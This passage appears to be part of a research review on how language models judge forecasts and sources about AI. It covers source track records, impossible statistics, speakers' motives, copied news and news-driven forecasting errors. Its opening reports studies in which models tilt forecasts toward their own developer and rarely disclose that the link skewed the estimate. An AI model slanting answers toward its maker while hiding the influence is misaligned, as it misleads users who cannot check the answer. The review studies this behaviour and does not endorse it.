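The Claude models favoured Anthropic, the GPT models were neutral on average, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Most of these shifts are small next to the disagreement among human forecasters. They still matter, because a user who asks the question once has nothing to compare the answer with.

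No single answer can show whether the company's name affected it, so Betley and colleagues estimated the share of affected answers from the whole set. Let a be the share of favourable answers when the question names the model's maker, and let b be the share when it names another company. If affected answers are always favourable, and the rest are favourable as often as they would be for any other company, the affected share is (a − b) / (1 − b). In an invented example where a is 60% and b is 50%, the affected share is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%.

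They then checked whether the models disclosed the influence. In AI Bubble, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that it had affected the estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 began one answer by saying that Anthropic had made it and advising some scepticism. It then gave a 45% chance that the bubble would burst, compared with a median of 50% when the user named another company. In AGI Tweet, models mostly didn't mention a conflict at all. Across both tasks, every model said in at most 1.7% of its answers that its link to the company had skewed the estimate.

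A disclosure like the one in that example is better than none, but the user still can't tell from it whether to raise or lower the number, or by how much. The disclosure may even make the answer seem more trustworthy than it is.

The same bias can affect which evidence a model cites. In another task, a user with an interesting job was offered a duller but better-paid one and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs in 50% of its answers, compared with 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic and the offer came from elsewhere. The paper makes a dull job easier to accept, so citing it helps the company making the offer. Fable mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of answers when Anthropic made the offer, but in 6% when Anthropic was the current employer.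 Nobody has published the same test with forecasts in place of research papers, but the result suggests that a model's maker could influence which sources a user hears about.

Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. They developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude models first, so they were more likely to keep tasks that exposed a bias in Claude. A neutral result is also hard to interpret, because GPT-5.5 may be good at keeping a preference for OpenAI out of its forecasts or may have no such preference. The GPT models weren't neutral in every task, either. When GPT-5.4 graded answers to two sets of questions, it chose those labelled GPT-4o more often than those labelled Claude Opus 3 in one set, although the same model had written all the answers.

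### Training text, later training or real differences

The results could come from the training text, from the further training that turns a model into an assistant, or from facts about AI that the models have learned correctly.

Training text is the most natural explanation for the results that almost all models share. Developers in the United States and China train their models separately, yet the models in Kauk's study gave similar estimates of catastrophe, and the Chinese models' estimates were only slightly higher. All 11 models in the salary and education experiments favoured AI. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate AI with growth and promise from public writing, and that training on text written by models strengthens the association. They didn't test either idea, and as the previous section explained, a model's answers don't directly reflect the balance of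 text on the web.

Later training can change how models state probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama gave models the same scenarios before and after this training. The study's score fell in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. Some of the Llama models without the later training produced usable answers only about 60% of the time, so the sizes of the Llama increases are uncertain. The score doesn't measure optimism, but the experiment shows that two developers' methods can shift the same kind of answer in opposite directions. This makes later training a less likely source of a lean that all models share, unless the developers have something in common, such as rewarding replies that sound helpful and ambitious.

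It better explains the lean towards a model's maker, which differs between developers. Betley and colleagues point to the documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude discusses the company's mission and Claude's importance to its commercial success, though it also tells Claude not to favour Anthropic's interests when helping users. OpenAI's equivalent rules out treating revenue as a goal in itself. This explanation fits the results for Claude and GPT but doesn't explain why Gemini leaned against Google. Nobody has tested it by changing the documents and retraining a model.

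Real differences between companies could explain some of the AI Bubble results. A model might reasonably think the user wants to know how one company would fare, and Gemini's reasoning sometimes discussed Google's strengths and risks. That explanation doesn't work for AGI Tweet, because the question covers AGI from any company, and a tag at the end of someone else's post is almost no evidence of whether AGI will arrive.

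Bias in favor of AI is harder to identify where AI has actually succeeded. A model that expected unusually fast growth would have predicted AI companies' revenue well in 2025, but not employment. Accurate revenue predictions wouldn't excuse its errors about the number of degrees, because the correct counts already existed.

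## Whether models weigh a source's record and motives

A model's answer may draw on an article the user pastes in or on several that a search returns. A source that has usually been right should influence the answer more than one that has often been wrong. A claim should also count for less if the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true. Researchers have tested models on both points, but with invented disputes, exam questions and product recommendations, not with predictions about AI.

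### How much a better record should count

Suppose a forecasting panel has been right on 80% of past yes-or-no questions and a software vendor on 55%. They disagree about a new question, and a reader initially considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. If the panel and the vendor make mistakes independently, then out of 100 yes-or-no questions, the panel alone will be right on about 36 (0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36) and the vendor alone on about 11 (0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11). The panel will be right in about 36 of these 47 disagreements, or 77%.

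This is an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds on an answer by how likely the evidence would be if the answer were right, divided by how likely it would be if the answer were wrong. Here that ratio is 0.36 / 0.11, or about 3.3, so even odds become 3.3 to 1. But if the reader had given "yes" only a 10% chance before the panel predicted "yes", the probability would rise to only 27%, and the vendor would still probably be right.

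If the panel and the vendor swapped track records, the probability that the panel's answer is right would fall from 77% to 23%. A reader who had to pick one answer would follow the better record each time, and so would switch from the panel's answer to the vendor's. A model that always switches in a forced choice therefore isn't necessarily overconfident.

### Recognising a record without using it

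Zhang and colleagues used forced choices of this kind in their history swap. They invented 500 cases and gave them to 13 models. In each swap, one observer's earlier reports had matched later checks seven times out of eight, and the other's four times out of eight. Someone who is right half the time on a two-way question provides no information, so a reader who took these records at face value would favour the better observer's answer by 7 to 1.

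The table shows results from the 300 most tightly controlled cases. The last column comes from a separate set of requests, in which the researchers reversed the order of the reports in the text.

| Model | Recognised the better record | Shift when observers exchanged records | Shift when reports exchanged places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.2 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 1.0 point |
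| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 2.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 13.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points | 28.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points | 43.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 8.2 points |

The other five models were smaller and recognised the better record less often. The eight in the table almost always recognised it, but this was little guide to whether they used it. GPT-5.4 and the three Qwen models responded more to the order of the reports, which has no bearing on who is right, than to the observers' records. All four tended to favour the later report.

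Occasional failures to recognise the better record don't explain the small shifts. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the cases in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified it both times, the shift was still 0.7 points. But the models were worse at comparing records than the table suggests. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-5.4 recognised that they were equal in only 4.3% of cases and Qwen3.8-27B in 0.3%, while Grok 4.3 always did. A model that can rank two unequal records may still wrongly report a difference between two equally good forecasters.

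Some features of the test may have reduced the shifts. Each case included a trusted record of how things stood earlier, so a model could have assumed that nothing had changed since. In the swap, both reports identified the object only partially, which made them weaker evidence. The Qwen models ran with reasoning switched off, while the commercial models used their providers' own settings. Restating the records just before the question increased the shifts in two of the Qwen models.

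For AI forecasts, the low scores are more informative than the high ones. Zhang and colleagues put both records in the prompt, in the same format and close to the disputed reports. A model that ignores a record in those conditions seems unlikely to use one it has to remember or look up. GPT-6 Sol made perfect use of the record it was given, but the test didn't require it to notice a missing record.

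### Following sources that are no better than chance

A model could also go wrong by giving weight to a source that deserves none. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested this with four-option multiple-choice exam questions. They told two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, which option an independent predictor had chosen and how accurate the predictor was. They also explained that when the predictor was wrong, it chose at random among the wrong options.

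If the predictor is right with probability r, its choice should multiply the odds on that option by 3r / (1 − r). At 25%, chance on a four-option question, this factor is 1, so the prediction should not change the odds. At 75% it is 9. At 5% it is about 0.16, so the option should become much less likely. The researchers asked each question 200 times under each stated accuracy and kept the predicted option the same throughout.

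| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Correct response | Gemma chose the predicted option | Qwen chose the predicted option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction given | – | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 0% | Rule the option out | 73.2% | 79.1% |
| 5% | Move away | 70.8% | 83.5% |
| 25% | No change | 71.8% | 84.6% |
| 75% | Move towards | 73.0% | 89.5% |
| 95% | Move towards | 75.3% | 93.6% |

Most of the effect came from mentioning an option at all. A predictor no better than chance raised the option's share by about 23 points for Gemma and 35 for Qwen. Increasing the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% changed the share by only 4.5 points for Gemma and 10 for Qwen.

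Both models chose an option less often when told directly that a professor thought the answer was *not* that option. But they failed to infer that a prediction from a source that is nearly always wrong counts against the predicted answer.

In the experiment that gave the study its title, a suggestion from the user's dog typically multiplied the odds of the suggested option by about 11 for Qwen and 8 for Gemma. A professor's suggestion multiplied them by about 47 and 31, so the models did distinguish between the two sources. Yet even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" made the suggested option slightly more likely on average. In one example, Gemma treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction it had to follow.

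Guo and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for going along with suggestions. They trained a very small model on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, but followed the informative one more. This shows that such rewards can produce the behaviour, but not that they did so in Qwen or Gemma.

Both tested models have only a few billion parameters, so these figures shouldn't be applied to large commercial systems. But the result resembles the earlier finding that 13 models, some much larger, changed their answers about as much for unreliable news sites as for reliable ones. If the result holds for forecasts, adding "this company's predictions are usually wrong" to a vendor's prediction of 2027 wouldn't fully cancel the effect of mentioning 2027.

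### Deciding when to rely on a partner

Someone relying on a source usually has to choose whether to act on its claim, check it first, or pay for protection against error. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three successive decisions. The model might delegate a task, pay for a test of the partner's work, or take over. The prompt describes how the partner behaves and what each action costs, so the researchers could calculate which action had the lowest expected cost for each decision.

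GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Their typical mistake was buying unnecessary tests rather than being gullible. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was to skip a test, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. More than half of all the unnecessary tests would have been worthless even if they were free, because no result could have changed the next decision.

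Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of situations that differed only in the evidence about the partner or in how that evidence arose. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its action between the two situations exactly when it should have, but in 14% of pairs at least one of its actions was wrong. For example, the cheapest option was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and to switch to a contract that tied pay to performance after a partner failed. Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. It responded to the evidence in the right direction but chose too much protection both times.

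Qwen3.8-27B ignored the observers' records in the history swap, but it chose the best action on both sides of 29 of Chu and Huang's 36 pairs. The best action was the same on both sides of only five pairs, so Qwen must have changed its action correctly in at least 24. It can evidently use evidence about reliability when the prompt sets out costs and consequences, so its score of zero in the history swap reflects how it handled that kind of question rather than a general inability to use such evidence.

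Someone planning an office's staffing around a vendor's AI forecast must similarly decide whether to spend a week checking the vendor's past predictions. The answer depends on whether the result could change the plan. But the vendor's page won't give the probabilities and costs that Chu and Huang put in their prompts, so the model would have to estimate them before doing the calculation.

### Accepting impossible statistics

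A source without a known record can still provide evidence of its quality, such as a method, a sample size or a range. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models check such details. They gave six models invented workplace conversations in which four sources offered different estimates of the same quantity, and asked for a single best estimate. In one conversation, an analyst used data on 2,400 accounts to estimate that 75% of a company's customers would stay, with a 95% confidence interval of either 72–78% or 74.97–75.03%.

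The sample is too small to produce the narrow interval. For a proportion p and a sample of n, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.7 percentage points here. A margin of 0.03 points would require about eight million accounts.

When Pradhan and Goley showed each model only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, all six identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. They caught two other impossible figures less reliably. In a public health conversation, the fabricated figure was a correlation of 0.97 between two ways of tracking a disease, higher than the quality of the measurements allowed. Detection ranged from 20% for GPT-5.4 to 97% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a marketing conversation, the analyst gave a p-value of 0.00003, meaning the chance of a result at least as strong if the advertising had no effect. The experiment could divide its 14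 regions into two equal groups in only 3,432 ways, so the p-value couldn't be below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. No model noticed this more than 23% of the time.

The researchers then measured how much weight the analyst received when the other three sources disagreed:

weight = (model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's estimate − others' average)

A weight of 0 means the model ignored the analyst's figure, and 1 means it adopted that figure. If the others averaged 82% and the analyst put the figure at 49%, a weight of 0.67 would give an estimate of about 60%. Across the three subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst a weight of 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 gave the analyst less weight when the statistics were impossible, 0.48 compared with 0.58. On average across all six models, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased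 the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

These averages hide a difference between the subjects. Pradhan and Goley also calculated each source's share of the total influence on the estimate. In the customer conversation, the analyst's share with Claude Opus 4.5 was 72% with valid statistics and 60% with either impossible statistics or none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed almost the same pattern. For these three models, the absurdly narrow interval added little or nothing to the analyst's influence, but didn't reduce it either.

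The public health conversation is better evidence that models fail to use what they know. Claude Opus 4.5 caught the impossible correlation 96% of the time in isolation, but in the full conversation the analyst's share of influence was 75% with the valid correlation and 84% with the impossible one. The marketing result is less informative because models rarely manage the check it requires, even when asked.

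Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible customer interval in 15% of its written reasoning, but in about two-thirds of those cases it still endorsed the analyst. Technical language didn't always sway the models, however. When the analyst described a sophisticated method that didn't suit the question, the estimate moved little more than it did for a bare claim.

Pradhan and Goley looked for an explanation inside two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity as the models processed the messages. When a model processed only the analyst's message, a classifier could tell valid statistics from impossible ones, even on a subject it hadn't been trained on. When the model processed all four sources together, the classifier did little better than chance at this, though it could still detect whether the method sounded suitable. The missing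 information might remain in a form too complex for simple classifiers to detect, but the result suggests that these models represent analytical language more reliably than faulty numbers when they combine sources.

The finding applies to AI forecasts more directly than the history swap does, because forecasts often come with methods and ranges. A genuine forecast with a suitable method should benefit, and it deserves more weight than a bare claim. But a vendor could get the same benefit by describing a plausible survey and adding a narrow range that the survey couldn't support. Forecasts are also harder to check than the analyst's interval, because no formula based on sample size can prove that a range such as 2029 to 2031 for the automation of office work is too narrow.

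### Discounting advice from people who gain from it

A speaker's motives matter because they affect how likely the speaker would be to make a claim if it were false. Suppose an unpaid reviewer recommends 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones. If half of all products are good, a recommendation raises the chance that a product is good from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. A paid reviewer who recommends 90% of good products and 80% of bad ones raises it only to 53%. The paid recommendation is very weak evidence that the product is good, but it isn't evidence that the product is bad. Similarly, a model would be wrong to ignore Mustafa Suleyman's job at Microsoft when judging his forecasts, but it would also be wrong to consider a forecast less likely than before because he made it.

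Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models apply this kind of discount. They began with a game in which one player estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image. That player then saw another player's estimate, either offered as advice or glimpsed in secret. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further towards answers seen in secret than towards advice, as people do. The models also trusted the other player more when the two shared a reward than when they competed.

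In a second experiment, a stranger, a neighbour, a friend or a lover recommended something in finance, property or medicine, and stood to earn between nothing and $1,000 from the recommendation. Wu and colleagues compared the models' ratings with a mathematical model of a rational listener. It assumes that a speaker chooses words to increase

λ × (listener's benefit) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's benefit),

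where λ is 1 for a completely unselfish speaker and 0 for a completely selfish one. The listener doesn't know λ, but can estimate it from the relationship and then work out how likely the speaker would be to recommend something poor.

The ratings of models without extended reasoning followed this rational standard well, with correlations above 0.78. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Their correlations with people's ratings were above 0.9. Reasoning models were worse at judging motive, and their ratings had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.72 with the standard.

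Models did much worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues gave them transcripts of 300 sponsored passages from YouTube videos, for products such as NordVPN and AG1 nutrition, and asked about each product's quality. The correlation between the models' judgements and the rational standard fell below 0.2. The payment was one detail in a long, friendly sales pitch, and the models often failed to base their judgement on it. Prompting them to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives brought their judgements closer to the standard, so at least some of the problem was a lack of attention to those factors.

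A correlation shows whether a model discounts the right speakers more than others, but not whether it discounts them enough. A model that rated every product 20 points too high could still have a correlation of 1. The rational standard also depends on assumptions about how speakers behave, and the researchers didn't compare the ratings with independent tests of the products. The results are therefore better evidence about models' sensitivity to motives than about the accuracy of their final judgements.

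Models may also judge motives too kindly. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models rated a whistleblower as less self-interested and less intent on harm than people did, and as more motivated by duty and concern for others. They compared these ratings with estimates from the models' internal activity. The low ratings for bad motives matched a weak internal signal, so they weren't just a politely softened version of a harsher internal judgement. The ratings for good motives were higher than the internal signal. A whistleblower is an unusual case, and people's ratings aren't necessarily correct, but similar leniency towards executives would make a model less likely to discount their claims.

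Most promotional claims about AI resemble the YouTube passages more than the simple stories. Suleyman's interview contains arguments, examples and a date, but no statement of how much Microsoft would gain if readers believed his forecast. A model may have learned that Microsoft sells Copilot and still not connect that fact with the forecast. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make the connection more often.

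### Earlier tests of credibility

One of the first studies of how models choose between conflicting web pages found that signs of credibility had little effect on their choices. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real passages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", asked for an answer, and repeated this with other pairs and in both orders. A passage's win rate was the percentage of these comparisons in which the model gave the answer that the passage supported.

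Making a passage look more relevant raised its win rate the most. Adding an opening line saying the text was about the user's question helped substantially. Scientific references and a more confident tone usually made no difference or slightly reduced the win rate. When the researchers directly asked the five models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, how convincing a passage was, the ratings had little connection with its win rate. Zhang and colleagues later measured a similar gap.

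Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and publication dates and told the models to use only the supplied text, so the models couldn't use what they knew about a publisher. The newer models Pradhan and Goley tested did respond to a description of methods, perhaps because it explained where a particular number came from, whereas a reference added to a web page may have little to do with the page's main claim.

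Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, science questions with evidence that contained the right answer. They attributed the evidence either to a reputable source or to an individual or anonymous post. The models' stated confidence was higher with the reputable source, but their accuracy didn't always rise.

None of these older models is still among the best, so the results are mainly a warning about what to test. A vendor's page titled "When will AI do most office work?" matches a user's question almost word for word, much more closely than a panel report that calls the same subject "performance at the 90th percentile across non-physical occupations". If current models still favour obvious relevance, the vendor's page starts with an advantage that doesn't depend on either source's record.

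### Forecasts without a printed record

A news story about an AI prediction rarely gives the forecaster's past scores. To use them, a model must find them and judge whether they come from similar questions. Superforecasters' general record, for example, would have been a poor guide to the accuracy of their forecasts of AI benchmarks.

The experiments also describe a source's record as a number of correct reports, but good forecasters give probabilities, so a model would need their Brier scores on the same or similar questions to compare them. The calculation for two disagreeing sources also doesn't apply when the forecasts are about different things, such as Metaculus' forecast of employment and Suleyman's prediction about tasks.

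Short records are also a problem because luck can produce a good one. A commentator who is right 55% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting at least seven out of eight independent yes-or-no predictions right. Among 50 such commentators, about three would have a record as good as the better observer's in Zhang and colleagues' cases. Journalists and conference organisers are more likely to quote those three than the other 47, so even a model that found a record beside a prediction would still need to account for how many other forecasters had tried.

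## What happens when promotional claims outnumber forecasts

A search about AI and office work might return one report from a forecasting panel and a dozen pages that repeat a software vendor's prediction. Suppose, as before, that the panel has been right on 80% of past yes-or-no questions and the vendor on 55%. When the two disagree, the panel is right about 77% of the time. If the other pages copied the vendor, and would have done so whether the prediction was right or wrong, they add no evidence, and the probability that the panel is right should stay at 77%.

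A reader who treats each copy as a separate source will reach a different answer. The panel's record favours its answer by 0.80 / 0.20, or 4 to 1. The vendor's record favours the opposite answer by 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22 to 1. If the reader counts n pages as independent, then

odds on the panel's answer = 4 / 1.22ⁿ

With six pages, the reader gives the panel's answer a 55% chance. With seven, the chance falls just below 50%, because 1.22 to the seventh power is slightly more than 4. With 20 pages, it is 7%.

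The multiplication is valid. If seven firms had each studied the question separately, and each had a 55% record, the reader would be right to side with them by a narrow margin. The mistake is assuming that the seven pages came from separate studies, which is often hard to tell from the pages themselves.

A reprint can be some evidence that a claim is true if the outlet checks the claim first. If an outlet reprints 60% of the true claims it receives and 40% of the false ones, each reprint raises the odds that a claim is true by a factor of 1.5. A newspaper can check a claim about last year's sales this way, but when an executive makes a prediction about 2030, it can check only that the executive said it.

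### Copies in the news

Copying is common in ordinary journalism. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a nearly identical article at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and would have missed many copies. Most of the 12,243 groups of copies involved two outlets, but 835 involved at least six. In the 150 matched pairs that the researchers examined, the most common causes were news agency stories and sharing between papers with the same owner.

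Software can easily miss reworded copies. The same program found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second test, which checked whether a later article added new names and figures, caught most machine rewrites but only 17% of real cases in which two journalists had written up the same source differently. If a dozen vendors each use a chatbot to reword the same prediction, the two methods may not reliably show that the pages have a single origin.

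### How models respond to copies

Metales and colleagues then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, attributed them to invented news outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
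|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models could not detect that the claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so accepting a claim was not in itself a mistake. But if the copies came from one story, they should not have affected acceptance, and they affected it greatly in the two smaller models. The number of outlets also mattered. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet.

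The models had to answer "true" or "false", which hid most of the effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro and made it seem to do better. Its rise from 64% to 76% in that format could be due to chance, but when the researchers also allowed "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports.

The model overreacted to the note about a shared source. Three reprints of one story are still one report, so the note should have returned its acceptance rate to about 64%. Instead, the model rejected every claim, including the true ones. A model that reacts this way would reject a sound forecast merely because many newspapers had reprinted it.

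More copies of a claim don't always make a model more likely to accept it. In Llama and phi4, the first two extra copies had a very large effect, but further copies weakened it, and both models accepted fewer claims after ten identical copies than after three. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran over ten million trials on 12 models and found that successive messages had less combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. Real models therefore don't multiply by a steady 1.22 for every page, as the reader does.

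### Preferred sources and repeated ones

In those tests, no source contradicted the repeated claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied direct conflicts between sources, using 7,440 pairs of tables created for the study about invented people, buildings, events and other subjects. The tables in each pair differed in only one detail, such as a date of birth. Thirteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the two values.

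The models first saw the tables without sources, and then with invented sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, social media users or private individuals. The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability a model gave each answer. They presented every pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first table wouldn't be mistaken for trust in its source.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models placed both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Every model also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

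Repetition reversed the ranking. The researchers set one table from a government agency against a conflicting answer from social media, the least trusted kind of source, and presented the social media answer in three ways:

| How the social media answer appeared | Average change caused by the extra support or repetition |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 percentage points |
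| The same user's table twice | 30.0 percentage points |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 percentage points |

The second user was a new source and could have justified some change. But printing one user's table twice, which added no new information, had almost the same effect, and all 13 models then preferred the social media answer. When a single table named both users, the models still preferred the government's answer. Repeating the text therefore affected the models' preferences much more than the number of users did.

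A model's preference for a good source can be weak. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, attributing one answer to a government agency and the other to a social media user moved the model's choice 3.4 points towards the agency's answer, while repetition moved it 33.2 points the other way. Schuster and colleagues also told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition, which helped but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking.

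They also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models stated the same preference that their choices had shown, but more strongly. In 38 comparisons, they stated the opposite preference. As in the history swap, asking a model which source is better doesn't reliably show which one it will follow.

The models answered without reasoning first, and the newest and largest commercial systems might handle such obvious repetition better. The study also didn't include companies or forecasting organisations, so their place in the ranking is unknown. But neither an institution's type nor its popularity shows how accurate its past predictions were. Mustafa Suleyman's prediction about office work appeared in the Financial Times, so it had the advantages of a newspaper's name and a large readership. A report from a forecasting panel that publishes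 its errors has neither advantage.

### When news makes forecasts worse

A birth date is already a fact when a source reports it, but a forecast depends on events that haven't happened. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) therefore tested models on 500 forecasting questions that had already resolved, most of them from Polymarket. For each question, a system searched a collection of 17.4 million news articles, selected relevant ones available before the forecast date, and condensed them into bullet points. A model then used these points to estimate the probability of the event. Only 15% of the events happened.

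| | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without news | 33% | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with news | 49% | 0.250 |
| Hermes 3 8B without news | 42% | 0.192 |
| Hermes 3 8B with news | 48% | 0.226 |
| Answering 15% every time | 15% | 0.127 |

With news, Qwen scored no better than someone who answered 50% to everything. The articles still helped both models rank events by likelihood slightly better. Given a random event that happened and a random one that didn't, Qwen gave the first a higher probability 72% of the time, up from 71%, and Hermes did so 75% of the time, up from 72%. But the models also gave possible events higher probabilities because the news covered them.

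Qwen's average forecast also rose with the number of articles, from 20% when the system found none to 46% when it found three to five. This comparison is weaker because each group contains different questions, and events that attract more coverage may be more likely to happen. The rise from 33% to 49% doesn't have that problem, since both averages cover the same 500 questions. An instruction to rely on past frequencies and distrust speculation, together with stricter selection of articles, lowered the average to 39%, still far above 15%.

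After testing unaltered news, Lu and Zhang added to each question five articles that supported only the answer "yes". Qwen's forecasts rose by an average of 21.5 percentage points when the articles carried the names of major news agencies, 21.2 points when they carried those of obscure websites, and 21.4 points when they carried those of the most common outlets in the collection. Five balanced articles raised forecasts by only 3.6 points, so the effect came mainly from the one-sided content.

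The balance of articles also affected the forecasts. One added article raised forecasts by 13 points and ten raised them by 27, so the extra articles added less on average than the first. When one-sided articles made up at least three-quarters of the material the model used, forecasts rose by 39 points. The effect was smaller on questions from Metaculus, which have longer horizons and more detailed resolution rules, but there were only 57 of these.

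It is too early to conclude that models in general ignore publishers. These models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Lu and Zhang note that larger ones may be more sceptical. The publisher's name may also have been missing when the models made their forecasts, because the instructions for condensing each article didn't require the model to keep it. In the study by Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, the source's name appeared directly above each table, and another source gave conflicting information. Models may use a publisher's name to choose between two conflicting sources but still give it little weight when all the articles agree.

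Kawada and Kellis suggest one reason a few articles can outweigh what a model already knows. Bayes' rule gives the starting odds full weight when combining them with new evidence. In arithmetic problems, nine models gave their own starting view only 20% to 65% of that weight once a message proposed an answer. At 40%, a model that began with odds of 9 to 1 against a claim would behave as if it had begun with odds of about 2.4 to 1. Nobody has measured this for forecasts about AI, but if the same effect occurs there, a well-grounded initial estimate would be easy to displace.

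### When news helps

Stronger models have also made worse forecasts after reading the news, but only on some subjects. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 questions, both with and without news extracts. Each question had up to ten extracts, all from before it was created. The table shows the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models.

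| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Each subject had only 25 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points, and the smaller differences may be chance. The study's Brier scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but received a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, for an average no higher than 0.34. The study may have treated some of the models' confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes" when calculating the scores.

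In one case, a model had to predict whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, it correctly answered no, citing precedent and obstacles to the policy. After reading headlines that such tariffs were "likely", it changed its answer to yes. The headlines described what officials might do, but the question was whether the tariffs would be in force by the deadline. A model could make the same mistake after reading an executive's statement that AI "could" replace most office workers.

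Another question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news articles, the model took MATS to be an academic programme and answered correctly. When the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model answered about that event instead. Terms such as "AGI" and "agent" present a similar risk, because their most common meaning online may differ from the one in a forecast's resolution rule.

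In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found that news improved models' forecasts on average. They gave models news, market prices, both or neither for 100 events from Prophet Arena, a benchmark they maintain that uses events from the prediction market Kalshi. Forecasts were worst with neither and best with both. Prices alone did almost as well as both, although adding news made the results more consistent. News helped more with politics than with sports or entertainment, and it sometimes made forecasts worse.

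Prophet Arena's result suggests that a single market price can greatly improve a model's forecasts. It doesn't show that a model would favor that price over more prominent sources, because the researchers put the prices in the prompt. Most long-range questions about AI also have no reliable market price.

### What AI search brings back

A model can give too much weight to promotional claims only if its search finds them, and users seldom look at the sources themselves. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises research by Chapekis and Lieb, which found that people clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

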